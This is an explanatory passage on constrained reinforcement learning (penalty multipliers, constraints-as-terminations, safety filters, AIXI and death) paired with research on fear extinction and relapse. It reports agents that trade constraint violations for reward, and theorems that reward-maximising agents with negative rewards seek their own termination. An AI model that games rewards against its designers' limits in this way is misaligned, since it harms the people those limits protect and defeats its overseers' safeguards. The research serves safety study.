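| 4 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 96 | 100 | 1 |

The penalty then jumps back to 144, and the cycle repeats every five rounds. The average over a cycle is exactly 0.2 harms per round, as the limit requires, but in one round out of five the robot causes 1 harm, which is five times the limit. If the task rewards increase tenfold, the break-even penalty becomes 1,000. Starting from 96, the algorithm needs 19 rounds to raise λ that far, during which the robot causes about 19 harms. With a fixed penalty of 200, the robot would keep causing harm indefinitely after the same change. Once training stops, however, the algorithm no longer adjusts its penalty either.

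Real agents change their behavior more gradually than this robot, but they also swing back and forth. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces this to the penalty weight λ being a running sum of past excesses. The weight keeps rising while harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm comes down to the limit. By then it is too high, and the agent becomes overcautious. The weight then falls until harm has risen to the limit again, when it is too low. In the paper's example, the weight lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the harm.

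Their remedy came from industrial controllers such as thermostats. They added one term for how far harm currently exceeds the limit and another for how fast harm is changing, so the penalty can start to change before a large excess builds up. This reduced the swings but gave the designer more settings to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how delay still leads to alternating periods of too little and too much caution. A neural network that sets a separate penalty for each state can make this worse, partly because it may also raise the penalty for safe states near a hazard.

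Even a perfectly stable penalty would allow some harm if the cost limit is above zero. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 25 as the standard cost limit in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In a typical Safety Gym task, where the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard, that limit allows 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Such a limit may suit motor wear, which is tolerable in small amounts, but it makes little sense for collisions with people. And because the limit applies only to the average, a robot that causes 20 harms in one run out of 100 and none in the others still meets a limit of 0.2. If the limit is zero, the penalty can rise but never fall under the simple update rule, because cost can't be negative. A few accidents early in training then leave the agent permanently more cautious.

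### How well the methods work in 2026

Agents trained with safety limits still exceed them often. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened during training on two simulated driving tasks. With the ordinary multiplier and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, agents were over the limit 68% of the time when pushing an object with a car and 81% of the time when driving a race car to a goal. The paper's method estimates disturbances in the training process, corrects the multiplier for them and tightens the limit gradually. The best version, which used another learning algorithm, reduced the figures to 29% and 34%.

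Violations during training matter less if the agent trains only in simulation and becomes safe by the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. Policies trained with the method of Stooke and colleagues exceeded the limit in 28% of cases with one learning algorithm and 38% with the other. With the new method, the rates were 14% and 12%. With one of the two algorithms, the safer policy also earned more reward.

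Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) directly compare penalties and cost limits in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They set two tasks in which following the prescribed route exactly would be unsafe. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a curve that left its lane by 0.7 meters on each side, and a drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a meter above the permitted ceiling. They trained each method ten times and tested each result on 1,000 runs. Error is the typical distance from the route, measured sideways for the vehicle.

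| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Safety filter | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty was much safer than either cost-limit method. It roughly doubled the vehicle's error but made little difference to the drone's. The cost-limit methods also depended heavily on chance during training, and in CPO's worst run the vehicle ended up 77 meters outside its lane. The result fits the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, by which a sufficiently large penalty should work in systems without randomness, such as these two simulations. It is weaker evidence that a large penalty would work for a delivery robot among pedestrians,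 where some risk remains whatever the robot does and the penalty may keep it from moving.

Before each action, the safety filter in the last row calculates whether a backup policy could still bring the vehicle or drone back to a safe state afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the action with the closest one that passes, so it doesn't depend on the size of a penalty. Yun and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe, provided that it starts in a recoverable state and that the designer's model of its motion is accurate. But when the researchers removed the filter from the trained drone, none of its runs were safe. An agent that has always trained behind a filter has had no reason to avoid the actions that the filter blocks.

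Filters can also learn from experience. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learned filter on a pole balanced on a cart and on a simulated walking robot. The filter reduced total failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe learning methods. But a learned filter still has to discover some dangers through failures, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee as one that starts with an accurate model.

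*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, concludes that robots trained under a cost limit still need safeguards while they operate, because their policies may propose unsafe actions. Such training can reduce how often the safeguards intervene. The survey cites SafeVLA, which applies cost limits to models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. SafeVLA lowered safety costs while maintaining task success.

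### What sets the size of pain

Natural selection presumably set how much injuries hurt, and it matched pain to danger only roughly. A paper cut hurts out of proportion to its danger, while a harmful dose of radiation may cause no pain at first. Pain can therefore be too strong or too weak for the harm, like a fixed penalty that a designer chose for other tasks.

The scale can also change within hours. Sunburned skin hurts at a touch that would normally be harmless, which protects the skin until it heals and the pain subsides. A Lagrange multiplier instead changes with the count of past harm, so the penalty falls after a long period without accidents, even if the hazard is as dangerous as ever.

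An artificial agent may accept more harm merely because someone multiplied its task rewards by ten and left the penalty alone, whereas a runner who ignores a painful joint to escape an attacker really does have more at stake. The value-based penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues guards against this effect of scaling, and Stooke and colleagues introduced a method that keeps the balance between reward and cost the same whatever numerical scales the designer uses. A termination signal also adjusts automatically, because an agent with more reward ahead of it has more to lose. Pain doesn't increase with the reward, so a runner with a sore joint will carry on if the prize is large enough.

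## What does ending the agent's rewards teach it?

A termination signal deters an agent only if the agent has future reward to lose. If that reward is negative, the signal works backwards.

### Resets, cutoffs and shutdowns

People use "termination" for three different events, two of which can follow when a simulated robot falls over during training. The simulator may put the robot back at the starting point, which is a reset and affects only what the robot experiences next. The training algorithm may also count the rewards after the fall as zero, or as a fraction of their usual size. This cutoff happens only in the calculation, so the robot can still get up and keep walking in the simulator. Programmers usually combine resets and cutoffs, but either can occur without the other.

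Shutting down a robot that is already in use teaches it nothing if it has stopped learning. Whether it would resist being shut down is a separate question.

A termination signal cuts off the agent's rewards, and it shapes the policy only during training. Once trained, a robot loses no reward when it breaks a limit, and any caution it shows is left over from training.

### A cutoff that comes in degrees

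The simplest rule cuts off all future reward as soon as the agent breaks any constraint. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, took the idea from people, who tend to stop at once when they meet danger and rarely learn how to behave safely in the middle of it. They proved that the best policy under this rule is also best for the original constrained problem, as long as the reward for termination is low enough. They also found that a learner whose every mistake ends the run sees only a small region around its starting point. To compensate, they added a network that helps the agent apply what it learns in one state to others.

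Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, made the cutoff partial. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations, and the training objective is

maximize E[ Σₜ ( Πₖ₌₀…ₜ γ(1 − δₖ) ) rₜ ]

Here δₖ is the termination probability at step k, and Π multiplies the factors for every step up to t. If the agent breaks no constraint, every δ is 0 and only the ordinary discounting remains. If δ is 0.25 at one step, the algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and at every later step by 0.75. The simulated robot keeps going, because the algorithm uses the probability to scale rewards, not to decide at random whether the run ends.

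The termination probability depends on how badly the agent breaks a constraint:

δ = maxᵢ [ pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1) ]

The violation vᵢ is the amount by which the agent currently exceeds constraint i, and mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violation. The designer sets pᵢ, the highest termination probability for that constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it at 1 for hard constraints, such as not hitting the ground with a knee. For soft constraints, such as limits on the torque (turning force) at each joint, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

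The rule becomes stricter as the robot improves. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-meters, the largest recent excess is also 3, and pᵢ has reached 0.25. A torque of 6 newton-meters then gives a termination probability of 0.25, and a torque of 4 gives about 0.08. Once the robot has improved and its largest recent excess has fallen to 1, a torque of 4 gives a probability of 0.25.

### Why yes-or-no termination failed

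Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. They first compared four training methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each:

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
| Yes-or-no termination | 0 | none measured |
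| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | none measured |

Yes-or-no termination probably failed because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of 60 constraints, so the algorithm multiplies every reward by zero. A robot that applies 6 newton-meters of torque scores the same as one that applies 4, so training doesn't favor the gentler movement. With graded termination, the gentler robot keeps more of its reward, and the algorithm can improve the policy gradually.

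The last row of the table shows that grading the probabilities isn't enough. That version also graded them, but they could go as high as 1 from the start, and the agent learned nothing either. An agent early in training has to be able to make mistakes and still earn some reward.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both of the other methods. The yes-or-no version was CaT with a different formula for δ, whereas Sun and colleagues had used their extra network to make early termination work, and their tasks had far fewer constraints. The CaT researchers also reproduced the penalty-based method themselves, and it learned only after they turned two of its constraints into rewards.

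The trained policies also worked on the real robot. Each of four policies was tested ten times per obstacle. The robot got past stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as itself in 79.4% of attempts, and it was over the torque limit 0.5% of the time. But it often failed to move when commanded to climb stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. The researchers then trained a version in which following the commanded speed was also a constraint, so failing to move reduced future reward too. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, and average time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%.

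### The price of a violation

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value Chane-Sane and colleagues used. Under their objective, a future without violations is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99 points. A single violation with a termination probability of 0.25 lowers that by about 25 points, to 74.25.

If the agent violates the constraint at every step, each step multiplies later reward by 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7425, and the total is 0.7425 + 0.7425² + 0.7425³ and so on, or about 2.9. An agent that always violates the constraint would have to earn about 34 times as much per step to match one that never does. Similarly, a single violation increases the agent's total reward only if it earns more than about 34 points in that step.

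This deterrent grows with the agent's rewards. If the designer multiplies them all by ten, the safe future is worth 990 and one violation lowers the agent's expected reward by about 250. To match safe behavior, constant violation must still earn 34 times as much reward per step.

But the cutoff protects only against a change that raises all rewards together. If the reward for one dangerous shortcut rises to 40 points while every other step still earns 1, the agent takes the shortcut. Smaller violations need less reward to be worthwhile. One that is a tenth as large as the worst recent violation has a termination probability of 0.025, so the agent gains from it once that step earns about 3.6 points. With a hard constraint at its full termination probability of 1, the agent keeps what it earned earlier but loses the reward for that step and everything after it, so no reward for the violation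 can make up for the loss.

The deterrent weakens when little future reward remains, even though a collision on the last step does as much damage as one on the first. With ten steps left, including the current one, and a termination probability of 0.25, a violation must earn about 4.2 points to be worth the risk. On the last step, 1.34 points are enough. Termination also does little to deter an agent that is stuck, because it expects to earn almost nothing anyway.

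Past violations don't give the agent more reason to avoid the next one either, because they reduce the value of all its options by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies a different rule, in which termination becomes more likely as bad behavior accumulates, much as a supervisor might lose patience.

### Later uses of the method

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used CaT to train legged robots that also manipulate objects. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues continued the lunar project in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), where they simulated a four-legged robot that had to walk over lunar ground and bring its arm to a target. In 5,000 ten-second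 episodes on easy terrain, the robot never broke a hard constraint, such as the ban on falling. It exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without soft constraints.

The robot broke its speed limit of 0.25 meters per second much more often, 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 meters away, so it could reach them in ten seconds only by moving at the limit the whole way. Going slightly too fast was penalized only lightly and helped it reach the target. The researchers regard this as the intended behavior of a soft constraint. It is also a clear case of reward override, and it shows why a designer shouldn't use a soft constraint for a harm that nobody would accept in exchange for finishing a task.

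Another 2026 paper, *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, identifies a flaw in the formula for δ. They trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. CaT divides each violation by the largest recent one, even if that one occurred in a different phase of the task. In an invented example, if harmless violations reach 100 units during the approach, a dangerous violation of 2 units during the grip has a termination probability of only 0.25 × 2/100, or 0.005. The researchers split such constraints into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials.

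A cutoff also doesn't keep the total amount of harm within a chosen budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* analyzes methods like CaT as maximizing reward while maintaining a probability of "survival", the chance that no violation has triggered a termination. With this approach, a simulated human body with 90 muscles learned to walk about as realistically as with a specialized method, and it reached its best gait after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. But on a simulated driving task with a fixed harm budget, one version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on the setting. According to the paper, the method discourages unsafe actions but doesn't rule any out.

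### When rewards are negative

Designers often give an agent −1 point per step so that it will finish quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a future without violations is then worth −99. A single violation with a 0.25 probability of termination raises that to −74.25, constant violation at the same probability raises it to −2.9, and breaking a hard constraint raises it to 0. The agent therefore has a reason to seek termination, and it scores best when it behaves most dangerously.

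Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never negative. A designer can meet that condition by adding a constant to every reward. This wouldn't change which policy is best in an endless task without terminations, but it does when there are terminations, because the agent collects the constant only while it survives. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* proves that the constant adds exactly its own size times the probability of survival to the objective, so it works as a bonus for staying alive. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. They added 0.5 points per step and replaced any negative total with 0. If the bonus is much larger than the reward for the task, standing still may become the best policy.

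Negative reward terms can cause problems even when the total is positive. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for its task and loses 0.4 for using power. During a violation with a termination probability of 0.25, the algorithm shrinks the power penalty to 0.3, and during a hard violation it removes the penalty entirely. High torque uses more power, so the penalty shrinks just when the motors are working too hard. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewarded their lunar robot for using little power instead of penalizing it for using a lot. With every term at or above zero, a violation can only lower the total.

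### An ideal agent that can die

The same reversal appears in the theory of much more general agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematically idealized reinforcement learner that no real computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

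Some of AIXI's models give probabilities for the next observation that add up to less than 1. If a model gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The zero follows from how the agent calculates value, so nobody has to program it.

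Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that real agents may not behave like AIXI.

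Other theorems concern AIXI itself, which has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it should put the probability of danger at 26%, and after fifty steps at 0.5%. It would reach the same figures even if the danger were real, because only its own death would be evidence of danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in a risky environment, relative to an otherwise identical safe one, never rises while it survives. Its estimate of the chance of death on the path it takes eventually falls to zero, whatever the true risk.

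This false confidence comes from taking risks and surviving them. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff, which would certainly kill it. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence about jumping and can go on believing that the cliff is deadly. But an agent that repeatedly takes a deadly risk and survives becomes less cautious each time, although the risk is the same.

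Hutter returned to the question of what the missing probability means in a December 2025 paper with Wyeth, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They know of no strong argument that it corresponds to a real chance of death, and suggest that it might equally represent ignorance, because the model has stopped making predictions. In that case, an agent could assume the worst about whatever follows. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the agent assigns the same values as it would if the missing probability meant death. If rewards are negative, the worst continuation is more negative reward, so the agent no longer treats the end of the predictions as an escape.

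In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent's choice depends on the lowest possible reward. A safe action gives 1 point. A risky one gives 2, but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the agent gets them. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always acting safely is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always taking the risk is worth only ⅔ if the missing probability means death. But if it means ignorance, and every reward is either 1 or 2, the worst the agent can expect after the predictions stop is 1 point per step. By their formula, taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it. Pessimism makes this agent reckless because its worst case is no worse than acting safely. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and don't claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism.

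### Why pain has to come before death

Neither an animal nor AIXI can learn from its own death. To learn about a deadly danger from its own experience, an animal needs a signal that arrives while it can still change its behavior. Heat nociceptors provide one by firing before tissue proteins start to break down, and the pain of a small burn teaches an animal to avoid a large one. Pain also comes in degrees, so an animal can tell that it is moving away from a harm before it is completely safe. Unlike yes-or-no termination, graded termination gives a learning algorithm similar information.

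A simulated robot can learn from its own "death" because the training algorithm keeps running afterward. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel with one shared policy, so a fall by any of them could improve the policy for all. This is closer to natural selection, which changes a population through the deaths of some of its members, than to one animal learning from pain. A robot that learns on its own in the real world can't learn from a failure that destroys it. Like an animal, it needs warnings that start below the level at which it breaks. The lunar robot's torque limits would provide such warnings because they are lower than the torque its motors can produce.

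Such warnings cover only the harms that someone thought to include. In the *SoloParkour* experiments, the real robot stayed within its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could safely supply, and the researchers think this damaged the batteries. They hadn't included battery current in the simulation or the constraints, so nothing in training discouraged the robot from drawing too much.

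## Why does fear return after it has been extinguished?

A warning protects an animal only while the animal remembers it. Learned fear is long-lasting, even through many harmless encounters, and it can return after it seems to have gone. In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face something they fear in a safe setting. The treatment helps many people, but their fear often returns after a while, and Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* that preventing such relapses may be one of the treatment's biggest remaining challenges.

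### What the simplest rule predicts

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which corrects an expectation by a fixed fraction of each surprise, cannot account for relapse. Suppose a rat has learned that a shock follows a tone, and its fear of the tone is 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.2, every tone without a shock removes a fifth of the remaining fear. One safe trial leaves 0.8, two leave 0.64, and ten leave about 0.11.

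In this version of the rule, that one number is all the rat remembers about the tone. A rat whose number has fallen to 0.11 is then no different from a rat that never learned more than a slight fear, and only another shock after the tone could make it more afraid. Three kinds of experiment contradict this prediction, and *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the main weakness of the rule.

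### Three ways that fear comes back

Spontaneous recovery is the return of extinguished fear after time passes. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, describe an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a cue, went through extinction in the same place, and then waited in their home cages for up to 14 days. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed when they met the cue again. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 similar studies in people, most of which waited only about a day. They concluded that the mechanism is still less clear than for other kinds of relapse.

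Renewal is the return of fear after a change of place, which for a rat can mean different floor bars, walls and smells. If a rat learns fear in one box and goes through extinction in a second, its fear tends to return in the first box and also in a third where it was never shocked. Renewal is weaker when the rat learned and lost the fear in the same box. It also varies between animals. In *Sex differences in the immediate extinction deficit and renewal of extinguished fear*, rats heard tones during extinction until they had almost stopped freezing, the stillness researchers use to measure fear. Some then heard five more tones in the same place and others in a new one. Only males showed renewed fear in the new place.

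*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) gives the example of patients who lose their fear of public speaking in the therapist's office and feel it again at work. For people, even an internal state, such as having drunk coffee, can serve as a context, just as a place can.

Reinstatement is the return of fear after a new shock that comes without the cue. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, gave eight rats three tones that each ended in a shock, and the next day 24 tones without shocks. During the last four tones, the rats froze 13% of the time. A day later they received two shocks without any tone, and the day after that they froze 54% of the time when they heard the tone. They couldn't have relearned the connection, because no tone had come with a shock since the original training.

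### A second memory beside the first

If extinction leaves the old memory in place and adds one that inhibits it, the tone has two meanings afterwards. According to this inhibitory-learning account, the rat uses its surroundings to tell which one applies. In a new place, where the surroundings don't indicate either meaning, the rat tends to respond as if the tone still signals danger. Brain studies support the idea of two memories. Carpenter and colleagues report that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, leaves animals able to learn fear and to lose it within a session, but impairs their later recall of extinction.

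Paskewitz and colleagues show that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce something similar if the place also counts as a cue. The rat's expectation of shock is then the sum of a number for the tone and a number for the place, and every surprise changes both. Suppose the tone starts extinction at 1.0 and the place at 0, again with a learning rate of 0.2. After the first safe trial, the tone is at 0.8 and the place at −0.2, so the sum is 0.6. After ten trials the sum is close to 0, so the absence of a shock no longer surprises the rat and it stops learning. But the tone is still at about 0.5, offset by the place, which has become a safety signal worth about −0.5.

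The same sums can produce all three kinds of relapse:

| Situation | Tone | Place | Expected shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of extinction | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tone in a new place | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two shocks without the tone | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| After half the place's safety value has faded | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, each shock is completely unexpected and raises the place's number by 0.2. The last row depends on the extra assumption that safety values fade with time and threat values don't. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a safety signal had lost some of its effect after 35 days, while a danger signal was as frightening as before.

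These sums can't explain two findings. A shock in one box should change only that box's number, but in *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002), shocks in the box used for extinction also brought back fear of the cue when the rats met it in a different box. And when an animal lost its fear of one cue long ago and of another recently, then meets both in the same place, it shows more fear of the first, although the place's number is the same for both.

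### Can extinction erase fear?

Very young animals provide the strongest hint that extinction can stop fear from returning. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) reports that in male rats about 18 days old, extinguished fear didn't return after a delay, a change of place or a new shock. Females of the same age showed all three kinds of relapse, so youth alone can't explain the result.

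Researchers have also tried to erase fear in adults. Recalling a memory seems to make it changeable for a short time, so they present the cue once to bring back the fear memory and begin extinction during that time. Carpenter and colleagues cite a combined analysis of human studies that found this method reduced the return of fear by a small to moderate amount. Individual studies have had conflicting results, and so have trials with patients.

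The memory may remain even when fear doesn't return in a test. For example, middle-aged mice may show no relapse after a fresh shock (reinstatement), but *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* reports that fear returned with time in every group of mice. It also cites evidence that damage to one brain pathway can prevent reinstatement without preventing the other kinds of relapse. Claiming that a fear memory has been erased therefore requires testing for at least all three kinds of relapse, and even then a different test might bring the fear back.

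### Inferring a new situation

An old fear could survive extinction if the animal infers that it is in a new situation. Theorists call this latent-cause inference, where a latent cause is a hidden situation that a learner infers to explain why certain events go together. When shocks suddenly stop following the tone, the rat may infer, correctly, that the experimenter's change of rules has created a new situation. It would then form a separate memory for that situation and leave the old fear unchanged.

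The learner can't be certain which situation it is in, so it updates its expectations for both. Berwian and colleagues explain that the learning rate for each situation is proportional to its probability. If the rat thinks there is an 80% chance that it is still in the old situation, one safe tone lowers the old fear from 1.0 to 0.84, with the usual learning rate of 0.2. If it puts that chance at only 5%, the tone lowers the old fear to 0.99, and ten safe tones leave it at about 0.90. The rat stops freezing because it believes it is in the safe situation. If a stray shock later raises its estimate of being back in the old situation to 50%, its expectation of shock jumps to about 0.45.

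In this theory, a learner infers that the situation has changed when large surprises continue, but revises its existing beliefs when the surprises are small. Removing the shocks gradually might therefore lead the rat to revise its original fear.

### Gradual extinction in rats

Gershman and colleagues tested this prediction. After the same three tone-shock pairings, every rat heard 24 more tones. One group heard them all without shocks. A gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that shocks became rarer, and a reverse group received them on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that they became more frequent. Nobody received a shock on the last nine tones. In one experiment the researchers tested for fear 30 days later, and in the other they did so after two shocks without the tone. The table shows how much of the time the rats froze during the tone:

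| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Giving rats five shocks during extinction made their fear less likely to return, but only if the shocks came at growing intervals. The result from the test after two fresh shocks is more convincing than the result from the test after 30 days. After 30 days, fear had hardly recovered even in the rats that had received no shocks during extinction, so there was little recovery for the gradual schedule to prevent.

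In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), Kennedy, Lee and colleagues made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. Their rats learned fear with shocks of 0.8 milliamps, then received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before the shocks stopped. Across six experiments, 46 rats treated this way showed less spontaneous recovery than 47 whose shocks had stopped abruptly. Giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not reduce spontaneous recovery, and neither did dropping immediately to the weakest shock.

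But when the rats had learned the fear in a different box, or three weeks before extinction began, more fear returned after gradual extinction than after an abrupt stop. These comparisons used only about eight rats per group. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a change of place or a long delay adds to the surprise, so the rat infers a new situation even when extinction is gradual. The latent-cause model they tested had predicted that gradual extinction would still help in both cases. The reversal is a serious problem for therapy, since patients usually start treatment long after the fear began and in a different place.

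The rat results don't prove that animals infer hidden situations, either, because shifts in attention could explain them. Paskewitz and colleagues reproduced the benefit of gradual extinction with a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in which a simulated rat's attention shifts. When shocks stop abruptly, the rat attends more to the place, which becomes such a strong safety signal that the rat unlearns less of its fear of the tone. When shocks gradually become rarer, it keeps attending to the tone and unlearns more of the fear.

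The two accounts of extinction also lead to different advice about how surprising exposure therapy should be. Berwian and colleagues describe a school of therapy, based on inhibitory learning, that tries to maximize the gap between what patients expect and what happens, to build a strong memory of safety. Latent-cause theory predicts that a large gap will leave the original fear intact.

### Why the human test was inconclusive

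*The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) repeated the rat design with 108 people, mostly young women. Each participant saw pictures of a fish and a bird, one of which came with an electric pulse that was unpleasant but not painful. The screen's background color served as the place, changing for extinction and then changing back. Participants rated how strongly they expected a pulse while electrodes measured their skin's sweat response.

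The experiment couldn't show whether gradual extinction prevents fear from returning, because the gradual group hadn't lost its fear. At the end of extinction, these participants still expected the pulse more after one picture than after the other, and their skin still responded more to that picture.

Their ratings suggest a reason. The pulses came on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, with each gap one trial longer than the last, so the next pulse in the series would have come on trial 21. The participants' expectations rose until that trial, near the end of extinction, and fell when no pulse came. They seem to have worked out the schedule, which the rats perhaps couldn't do. Wang and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and they recommend more safe trials or fewer pulses. Also, people who had received ordinary extinction showed no renewal in their skin responses, so on that measure there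 was no relapse for the gradual schedule to reduce.

Earlier human studies also had conflicting results. Wang and colleagues describe one with 31 people in which gradual extinction reduced startle responses after reinstatement, though the groups already differed at the end of extinction. Three later experiments, with 339 people in all, found no advantage, so the evidence for gradual extinction still comes mainly from rats.

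### Avoidance without evidence

All these experiments expose the animal or person to the cue. Outside the laboratory, a frightened animal usually avoids the cue, like the child who stays away from the stove and never finds out that it is usually cold.

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne published an experiment with dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came ten seconds before a strong shock through the floor, which a dog could avoid by jumping to the other side. The dogs soon learned to jump in time. When the experimenters turned off the shocks, many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

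Two-factor theory, the old idea that relief from fear rewards avoidance, explains why the dogs learned to jump. But each time a dog jumps successfully, it encounters the signal without a shock. Its fear should therefore extinguish, the relief should shrink and the jumping should stop. By the simplest rule, ten jumps would reduce the fear to 0.11. The theory also does not easily explain why well-practiced dogs jump promptly while showing few signs of fear, since they seem to have little relief to gain.

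Adding the signals' values, as with the tone and the place, may explain this. If the jump acts as a safety signal, its value can settle at −0.5 while the warning signal's stays at 0.5. The two add up to zero, so the dog expects no shock after jumping. It gets none, so it has no error to correct and the warning signal remains threatening.

Another answer is that avoided pain is itself a learning signal. When an animal expects pain and none comes, the surprise can strengthen whatever it just did, much as a reward would. Once avoidance works reliably, the surprise disappears, but nothing weakens the habit. In the learning model that Jepma and colleagues fitted to their volunteers' choices, the expected chance of pain changes only for the option the person chose, so avoidance can preserve a fear. If one painful trial raises that expectation to 0.72 and the person then stays with a painless alternative,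 it remains at 0.72. The volunteers didn't get stuck because the chances of pain kept changing for both options, so the alternative eventually hurt too.

Brain scans of 74 of the volunteers support the idea that people learn about danger and safety separately. Unexpected pain changed activity mainly in deeper brain regions, and unexpected relief from pain changed it in the frontal and parietal cortex. It is less clear which brain chemicals carry the signal. One prominent theory holds that a burst of dopamine strengthens successful avoidance just as it strengthens rewarded actions. Levodopa, which boosts dopamine, did speed up learning from avoided pain, but so did naltrexone, which blocks opioids. Neither drug detectably changed the brain's response to surprises.

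### When should an agent keep an old fear?

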